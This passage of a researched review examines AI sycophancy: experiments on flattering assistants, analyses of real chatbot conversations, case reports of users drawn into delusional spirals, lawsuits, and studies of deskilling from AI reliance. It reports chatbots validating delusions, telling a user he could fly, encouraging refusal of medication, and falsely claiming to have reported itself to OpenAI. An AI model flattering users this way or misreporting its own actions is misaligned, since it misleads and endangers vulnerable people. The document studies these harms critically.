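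In a choice experiment that comes closer to real behaviour, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. Some people may therefore have knowingly given up better advice, although the researchers did not ask whether they had noticed the flattery.

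### How far the studies agree

The studies use the word "sycophantic" for different behaviours and compare it with different alternatives.

| Study | What the sycophantic AI did | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approved of the user's conduct | An AI that condemned it |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validated the user's political views | An AI that challenged them |
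| Bo and colleagues | Supported mistaken technical beliefs | An AI that corrected them |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Agreed, reassured and gave way under pressure | A default AI and one told to be accurate |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirmed the user's views and reasoning | A neutral AI and a challenging one |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared sycophantic assistants with different alternatives. Sycophancy had clear effects on beliefs when the alternative was an assistant that pushed back, but small or undetectable effects when it was a neutral or default assistant. One explanation is that default assistants are already so agreeable that more agreement adds little. Another is that the harm comes mainly from the lack of correction. For example, a student with the wrong diagnosis stays wrong whether the chatbot praises it or says nothing. If the second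 explanation is right, an assistant would have to correct mistaken people, as well as stop flattering them, to help them.

The findings on approval are more consistent. People generally preferred an agreeable assistant to one that challenged them, although Bo's students rated their two chatbots equally. Companies that train assistants on user approval therefore have a reason to keep some sycophancy, and user ratings are a poor way to detect it.

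Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Cheng's team tested theirs between March and August 2025, and Ibrahim's experiments in early 2026 still used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Newer models were not always less sycophantic. In Cheng's advice test, GPT-5 endorsed users in 91% of the replies that took a position, the same as GPT-4o. The most recent model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 by the time the study appeared. Its results show that a default assistant could still side strongly with its user in 2026, but they don't show how strongly today's larger models do. The findings about people are likely to last longer, since they depend on how users respond to agreement rather than on which model they use.

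## Real conversations and case reports

In the experiments, researchers decided how the assistant would behave and usually chose the topic. Outside the laboratory, people bring their own questions and can continue a conversation for weeks. Some researchers have used AI models to analyse large numbers of these conversations. Journalists, clinicians and lawyers have documented individual users in detail, mostly after something went badly wrong.

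### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

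One of its ratings was for "reality distortion potential", the potential of a conversation to give the user distorted beliefs about reality.

| Rating | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| None | Gave accurate information and corrected misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flattered the user, or let a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validated questionable beliefs, or gave biased information |
| Severe | Confirmed delusional beliefs, or made information up |

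Every level describes the assistant's behaviour rather than what the user came to believe, so a severe rating does not mean that anyone was harmed. A conversation could be rated severe even if the user asked about a government plot only to see how Claude would react and was not misled. A user could also be misled in a conversation that received no rating. For example, if an assistant told the opinion writer that trade rose by 40% when the true figure was 4%, the transcript would not show the error.

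The model rated about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) as severe. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The study also rated the risk that users would hand over their moral judgements to Claude, and the risk that they would hand over their important decisions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those on software.

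Such a low rate is sensitive to small errors by the rating model. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is about 1,140. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,500 as severe, about 600 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The first model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The true rate could be higher or lower, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

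Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of distortion in conversations rated moderate or severe. In some severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" when users presented coincidences as proof that someone was watching them. The second most common was false precision, or exact-sounding claims about things nobody could know. Outright invention was less common.

The beliefs at risk most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, a user might describe an argument with her boyfriend, and the assistant, knowing only her side, might tell her that he is clearly a narcissist. She can't look this up as she could a trade figure. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and they rarely checked the claims against anything else. In most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

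### Signs that a belief had changed

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, for example because they said they believed it and acted on it. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had done something that seemed to go against their own values.

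The regret came mainly from this second group, who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives. They came back with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them. The reply to a bad message may show the sender within minutes that it was a mistake, while a person who thinks her colleagues are spying on her may never get such a clear answer.

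Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound. They examined each conversation separately, and a user who discovers an error a month later has little reason to return and tell Claude. But they used a model to judge from the text alone whether a belief was false and whether the user sincerely held it, and its mistakes could make the rates too high.

Users' ratings were a poor warning signal. The researchers analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values scored well below average, partly because expressions of regret were one of the signs used to identify them. The high ratings suggest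 that users did not notice a problem or did not mind it, but they don't prove that people prefer distortion, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

In the same rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May can't fully explain the rise, which took several months. People were also discussing personal topics more often, but the rate rose within those topics too. The newer models may also have made fewer plain mistakes. If fewer people left ratings to complain about mistakes, troubling personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they had become no more common.

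### How often users question an answer

Anthropic (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's work in its *AI Fluency Index*, based on 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each from a week in January 2026. In about 12%, Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a working program. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

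Users may question polished work less. They may also have checked it outside the conversation, for instance by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy courses how they check Claude's work, they usually described comparing it with something outside Claude. So the logs miss the most common kind of checking, at least among people interested enough to take a course. The biggest obstacle the participants reported was a lack of expertise in the subject.

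Users who kept refining their work with Claude were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who accepted its first response. Longer engagement may make people more critical, but a longer conversation also gives them more chances to question Claude, and people who distrust an answer may keep the conversation going for that reason.

### Chat logs from people who spiralled

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. They used an AI model to check every message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusional belief or the chatbot claimed to have feelings.

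Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained a marker of sycophancy, but one such marker was summarising what the user had just said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed, so they can't show which features are specific to spirals.

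Their checks show that the AI model's labels can be unreliable. Two researchers read all 133 user messages that the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, and agreed with the label on 82. For suicidal thoughts, they agreed on 69 of 81. One difficulty is telling role-play from belief, and role-play can turn into belief. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

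On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have become affectionate.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested whether newer chatbots still behave this way by giving them histories from the real conversations of 18 people who reported spirals. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours typical of spirals. This is a hard test because the histories already contain an older chatbot's flattery, and Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier delusional messages strongly influence what it writes later. The test is therefore better evidence of whether a chatbot would interrupt a spiral than of whether it would start one.

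### Eugene Torres

Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT for office tasks in early 2025. Chandra and colleagues recount that within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He asked whether he could fly if he thought hard enough, and ChatGPT told him he could, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, which summarises the New York Times article that made his case known.

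At first Torres thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine and did not know that it tended to flatter its users. When he later became suspicious and confronted it, ChatGPT answered, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It also claimed to have done the same to 12 other people.

When a user came to believe that ChatGPT had deceived him, it confessed and claimed to have 12 other victims. It was still agreeing with him, and it had no way of knowing about other victims because it can't see other people's conversations. The Intercept (2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT confessed to a crime it could not have committed. A chatbot's confession is therefore weak evidence about what it did or why.

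After Torres became suspicious of ChatGPT, he still relied on it to explain why it had been unreliable. Kashmir Hill, who reported his story for The New York Times in June 2025, wrote that Torres believed its confession too. By then he thought he was talking to a sentient AI and had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi on 6 May 2025. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), ChatGPT told him after 36 messages that he had "pierced the veil", and over the next two and a half weeks it convinced him that he had founded a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. The conversation ran to more than a million words (Fortune, 2025).

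Brooks had doubts from the first night, and he tried to check them.

| What Brooks did | What he heard back |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT if he sounded delusional, on the first night and many times after | "Not even remotely crazy" |
| Sent screenshots to four old friends | They were enthusiastic |
| Asked ChatGPT on 13 May if it was stuck in role-play | It said no, and that the discovery was real |
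| Wrote to security agencies and cryptographers from 15 May | One expert sent him test puzzles, then stopped replying |
| Asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the theory | If it were viable, he would be a modern Einstein |
| Told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania | It explained why his brother was mistaken |
| Asked Gemini on 24 May how likely the theory was to be wrong | The chance that it was right was "approaching 0%" |

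Most of these checks could not have worked. ChatGPT's statements about its own reliability came from the same source as the claims Brooks doubted, and his friends apparently knew no more about the mathematics than he did. Gemini was a separate source, but Brooks later realised that his first questions to it had been leading. Gemini's first answer may have been correct, since anyone whose theory did all that would be a genius, but it wasn't evidence that the theory worked.

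The experts' silence helped to change his mind. He had also emailed astronomers about a message from aliens that ChatGPT claimed to have decoded. A famous astronomer might ignore such an email whether or not the claim was true, so he could learn little from her silence. But he had written to dozens of junior researchers too, and he thought it much less likely that all of them would ignore a real discovery.

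He then asked Gemini a neutral question. After it answered, he spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT told him that none of it was real. Even then, it falsely told him that it had reported itself to a human team at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, examined the transcript and found that ChatGPT had no such function, which OpenAI confirmed. Adler also ran OpenAI's own safety tools on more than 200 of the messages. They classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique.

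Brooks had suspected flattery days earlier, when he asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become. ChatGPT cheerfully admitted that it had, which reassured him for a while. His suspicion came and went, and he kept asking ChatGPT to resolve it, whereas a user in the mathematical models who suspects sycophancy discounts the assistant's praise.

### How other people got out

Other people's spirals also ended with something outside the conversation. A man called James, who thought ChatGPT was alive, spent $900 on a computer to rescue it from OpenAI. He told NPR that he was still planning the rescue when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised himself (Michigan Public, *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). Joe Alary, whom Milton interviewed, spent more than $25,000 on equipment for an AI companion. He realised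 his mistake only after programmers he had hired looked at his files and found nothing usable.

An outside warning didn't always work the first time. Alary had already been in a psychiatric ward, where he refused mood stabilisers after his chatbot supported his doubts about them. Brooks had dismissed his brother's warning. James may have found a stranger's story easier to accept because it didn't begin with a claim that he was wrong.

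### Clinical reports, counts and lawsuits

There is still little published clinical evidence. Moore and colleagues cite two clinical studies. In one, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. In the other, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The search would have missed patients whose chatbot use didn't come up in an appointment or wasn't written down.

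Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, the support organisation that Brooks joined, had documented almost 300 cases by February 2026, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. The counts cover only people who came forward, or whose families did, and nobody knows what share of all cases they represent.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. This doesn't mean ChatGPT made them ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, more than four times OpenAI's figure, so many of these users could have been ill anyway. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because OpenAI counted signs in messages, not diagnoses.

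The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. Two legal organisations filed seven against OpenAI in November 2025, including Brooks's. *Une onzième plainte contre ChatGPT pour "psychose liée à l'IA"*, on the French technology site Clubic, counted a suit filed in January 2026 as the eleventh of its kind. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new complaints against the company in a single week of October 2026. Not all of these complaints are about delusions, since the states accuse OpenAI of a variety of illegal practices. Two of the private suits that the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that week allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

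A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, which lawyers select to win a case. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, the company blamed the harm at least partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

### Do chatbots cause delusions or accompany them?

The blogger John Gruber (2025) objected to how The New York Times presented Torres's story. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions, but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. On this view, Torres was already becoming unwell and happened to be talking to a chatbot.

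This view has some historical support, since people have built delusions around new technology for more than a century. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. If chatbots had not existed, some of today's patients might have had similar delusions about something else.

The usual reply, that people such as Torres and Brooks had no history of mental illness, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no one who develops a psychotic illness has a history of it before the first episode. In the suit that Clubic describes, a 21-year-old student with no psychiatric history came to believe that he was an oracle after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Doctors then diagnosed him with bipolar disorder, which often first appears at about that age. His illness might have begun that year even without ChatGPT,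 or the conversations might have brought it on.

A better argument for a causal role is that chatbots reply to their users. The influencing machine existed only in patients' minds, whereas ChatGPT told Brooks he was not delusional each time he asked, and gave him reports, code and letters to send. Randomized experiments have shown that sycophantic assistants can make people surer of themselves than assistants that push back. But the effects were modest, and researchers could not ethically try to produce a delusion.

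A chatbot could also worsen or prolong a delusion that it did not start. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. The evidence for this kind of harm is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill. Alary's chatbot encouraged him to refuse treatment, whatever started his spiral. Researchers could test whether chatbots also cause new cases by comparing rates of first-episode psychosis in heavy users and in similar people who use chatbots little. They would have to account for the possibility that people in the early stages of an illness use chatbots more.

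### Who is missing from the evidence

Logs of ordinary use can show how often an assistant validates a doubtful belief, but they seldom show what the user believed when the conversation ended. If Sharma's team had examined one of Brooks's conversations from before the last day, they would have seen a man who kept asking if he was delusional and kept accepting the assistant's answer. James's logs would not show the moment he realised he was mistaken, because it came while he was reading a newspaper.

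Case reports can describe that moment, but they can't show how common such spirals are. They come from people who eventually noticed, or whose families, doctors or lawyers did, so it isn't surprising that Brooks, James and Alary all got out with the help of something outside the conversation. People who grew suspicious early and closed the app don't appear in news stories, so the cases probably make suspicion look less useful than it is. People who still believe are mostly missing too, so the cases leave out most of the longest-lasting failures. People who have changed their minds also often misremember what they used to think, although Brooks's transcript preserves his doubts as he typed them.

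Researchers could combine both methods by asking a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, and surveying their beliefs at the start and again some months later. Until someone does, neither method is likely to detect smaller distortions. For example, a rating model that looks for delusions wouldn't flag the opinion writer who believes the 40% figure, and she can't report the error if she never learns the true figure.

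## Studies of skill and checking habits over time

When Anthropic asked people how they check Claude's work, they named a lack of expertise as the biggest obstacle. If relying on an assistant also reduces their expertise, they will get worse at catching its errors the longer they use it. Engineers faced the same problem in automated factories more than forty years ago.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator watches the system and takes over when it fails. Both jobs require skills that the operator used to practise all day and now seldom uses.

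An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The loss matters because operators usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, since people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running them by hand, which later generations would never do.

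The operator also has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, although the company may have installed the computer because people made those decisions badly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

People using an AI assistant usually have more time to stop and think than a plant operator does. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they had time. But people using an assistant can still lose practice, as operators can.

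In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for this kind of loss in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

### Losing a skill or never gaining it

People may do badly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or have it but are not trying. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) explains how the choice of comparison group affects what an experiment can show.

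Suppose three groups each judge 50% of claims correctly (the numbers here are invented). One group practises with an assistant, another practises alone, and the third does something unrelated. A month later, without AI, they judge 60%, 70% and 50% of new claims correctly. The group that used the assistant learned less than the group that practised alone, but lost no skill. Trattner also recommends delaying the final test, because an immediate one may pick up effects that soon wear off.

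### Experiments with students and programmers

The best-known school experiment is a randomised trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), published in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with a version of ChatGPT that would give them the answers, some with a version that gave only hints, and the rest without AI. They all then took a test without AI.

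| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT that gave answers | 48% more | 17% lower |
| ChatGPT that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students' performance in practice was a poor guide to what they had learned, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. The trial shows that students who used AI learned less from the practice, but because the test took place in the same session, it doesn't show how much either group would have remembered months later.

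In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first of their three experiments, participants did 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%.

The true gap is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass if they had the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

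A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. The AI users had practised less, and they may also have made less effort after losing their assistant without warning, since their pay did not depend on their answers. In the first experiment they skipped more of the final problems than the other group. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

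How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), also found that participants who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. In both experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

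In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill more directly related to checking AI's work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

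The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%), and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them what such errors look like. Four people who kept asking the AI to check or repair their code averaged 24% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, but these groups are too small to prove much.

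The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the study can't show whether AI impairs learning because the two groups worked under such different conditions. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the two ways of working as a whole, but it doesn't show which part of working with AI lowered the scores. The AI users spent less time writing code, for example, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

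A trial by Barcaui tested students after a longer delay. According to the blogger maroffo (2026), in *The word permanent isn't in the paper*, Brazilian business students who had used ChatGPT to study a course on AI scored 11 percentage points lower about six weeks later. The delay is long enough to rule out a brief loss of effort, but the result does not show that the difference is permanent.

Other experiments have found no harm, or a benefit. In a decision-making task that Trattner describes, Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it and made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards. In 2025, Kestin and colleagues reported that first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. But according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in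 Education*, a journal withdrew a meta-analysis (a paper combining the results of many studies) that had claimed ChatGPT improves learning.

### Following students for years

Researchers can't easily assign thousands of students to use AI or avoid it for years, so the longest studies compare people who chose for themselves. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county over 30 months. About 80% had started using AI by the end.

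The researchers estimate that six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been. The average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college were also about a fifth lower, although this effect took around two years to reach its full size. If the effect does take that long, short experiments understate the harm.

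The estimates are reliable only if students who took up AI would otherwise have progressed at the same rate as those who never did. A student who was already losing interest in school might have started using AI to finish homework quickly, and would have fallen behind even without it. Students also reported for themselves when they started using AI, although their teachers told them to look up the date they had registered.

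The pattern of losses suggests that they came from having AI do the homework. About 81% of the AI users finished homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that AI had probably done it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, even though their earlier marks had been no better than those of other AI users.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from millions of exercises on a commercial mathematics platform. It relies on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and in whether anyone supervised the students.

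Skilled people may use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly, but those linked to two elite competitions did not. The researchers suggest that contests that ban AI select for people who use it to supplement their practice. AI use may not explain the difference, because people talented enough to reach an elite contest might improve quickly with almost any method.

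Companies' records of AI use can't settle the question either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), these records show people using existing skills much more clearly than they show people learning new ones. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The students and beginners in these studies were still learning. To find out whether AI erodes existing skills, researchers have to study people who were already experts. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the work of 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. These doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

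In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
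| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight points, yet these doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they did before they started using it. Their own detection may have worsened so much that AI could not make up for it, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

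One possible explanation is a change in the centres' work. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they looked. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture.

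Even if AI was responsible, the doctors probably didn't lose decades of skill in a few months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. Doctors might recover from that more easily than from a real loss of knowledge, but patients whose adenomas they missed in the meantime would still be at risk.

There is also some evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". Budzyń's team wants randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

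### Changes in checking habits

People could keep their skills and still use them less. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues published a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks in which they had used generative AI. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

This was a single survey, so it can't show that anyone's habits changed. Workers may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which require less thought anyway. As Trattner notes, reports of reduced effort don't show a loss of skill, and thinking less about the output of a tool that is nearly always right may be a sensible use of time.

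In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tracked 67 people's ability to check information over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Discussing items with the chatbot raised accuracy on them by 21 percentage points.

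Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes. But they made these judgements immediately after talking to the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still relying on its help. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance.

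The study had no comparison group without AI, and participants judged only a few items at each stage, so it provides little evidence that they lost skill. It does suggest that a month of being corrected did not teach them to spot fakes, though some participants thought it had. About 27% started out sceptical and later became more confident in the AI, including one who said the AI had taught them to compare sources.

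### The EEG study of essay writing

The most publicised study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in June 2025. They had 54 people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Participants wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

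The ChatGPT group showed the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different regions is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

Weaker connectivity during a task is not evidence of damage. People use their leg muscles less in a lift than on the stairs, but measuring muscle activity in the lift can't show that their legs have weakened. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to report that the study showed AI was making people stupid.

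The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session with only 18 participants. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided all along. But the unaided writers had already practised this way three times, which could explain the difference even if ChatGPT did no harm.

Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also questioned its EEG analysis and pointed to inconsistencies in how it reported its results. The finding about quotations is easier to interpret and fits the memory experiments in which people struggled to recall which ideas had come from AI. A writer who can't remember what her essay claims is less able to notice when one of the claims is wrong.

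### When losing a skill does no harm

People have long given up skills that a tool made unnecessary. Most sailors can't find their position from the stars, and satellite navigation has made them safer. They still decide where to go and whether the weather is fit for sailing, and neither decision requires astronomy. On this view, someone who lets an assistant handle spelling or arithmetic loses nothing important and gains time for decisions that need judgement.

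Shen and Tamkin accept this for some programming skills. They left code writing out of their quiz partly because programmers can easily correct mistakes in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, by searching the web or asking an AI. Such mistakes are also usually easy to notice, because the program won't run.

Whether it is safe to lose a skill depends on whether something else would reveal the errors it used to catch. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite signals. Near the coast, a sailor can check a satellite position against a lighthouse or the depth of the water. Without the stars, a crew in mid-ocean may have few ways to discover that the position is wrong.

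How much accuracy a person loses as her checking gets worse also depends on how good she was at it to begin with, since checks on a very accurate assistant can introduce more errors than they remove. If her checks did that, getting worse at checking would not make her less accurate, provided she stopped overruling the assistant.

An expert can lose more. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and her checks raise that to 97%. After years with little practice, she corrects only 10% of the assistant's errors and overturns 1% of its right answers. Her final answers are now right about 94.5% of the time, slightly less often than if she accepted every answer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an expert could keep checking answers after her checks had stopped helping. She might not notice, because nobody tells her which errors she missed.

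### Which skills checking requires

Shen and Tamkin consider three abilities important for overseeing AI-written code: finding errors, reading code, and understanding the ideas behind it. Checking ordinary text takes similar abilities. To question the trade figure, the opinion writer needs to know that a 40% rise would be unusual and where to find the real number. To notice the slant, she needs to know the case against closing the high street well enough to see that it is missing. She doesn't need to be able to write a fluent article alone to do either.

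Most of the studies did not test these abilities directly. An exam taken without AI shows whether a student can solve equations, which is related to spotting a wrong solution but not the same. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a student can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. The programming quiz came closer, because people had to find errors. So did the endoscopy study, since a doctor who finds adenomas unaided could also find one that the AI had failed to mark.

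A more direct test would assign people at random to use or avoid an assistant for some months, then plant errors in its answers and count how many each group caught. The experiments on wrong advice measured how well people caught errors in a single session, without the months of use beforehand.

Until someone runs such a test, there is more reason to worry about beginners than about experts. Some of the evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them comes from randomised trials. The main evidence that AI erodes an established skill is the endoscopy study, whose results have many other possible explanations. An experienced programmer who hands routine work to an assistant has already seen thousands of bugs, but a beginner who does the same may never learn to recognise them. Bainbridge's contemporaries had a similar fear about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

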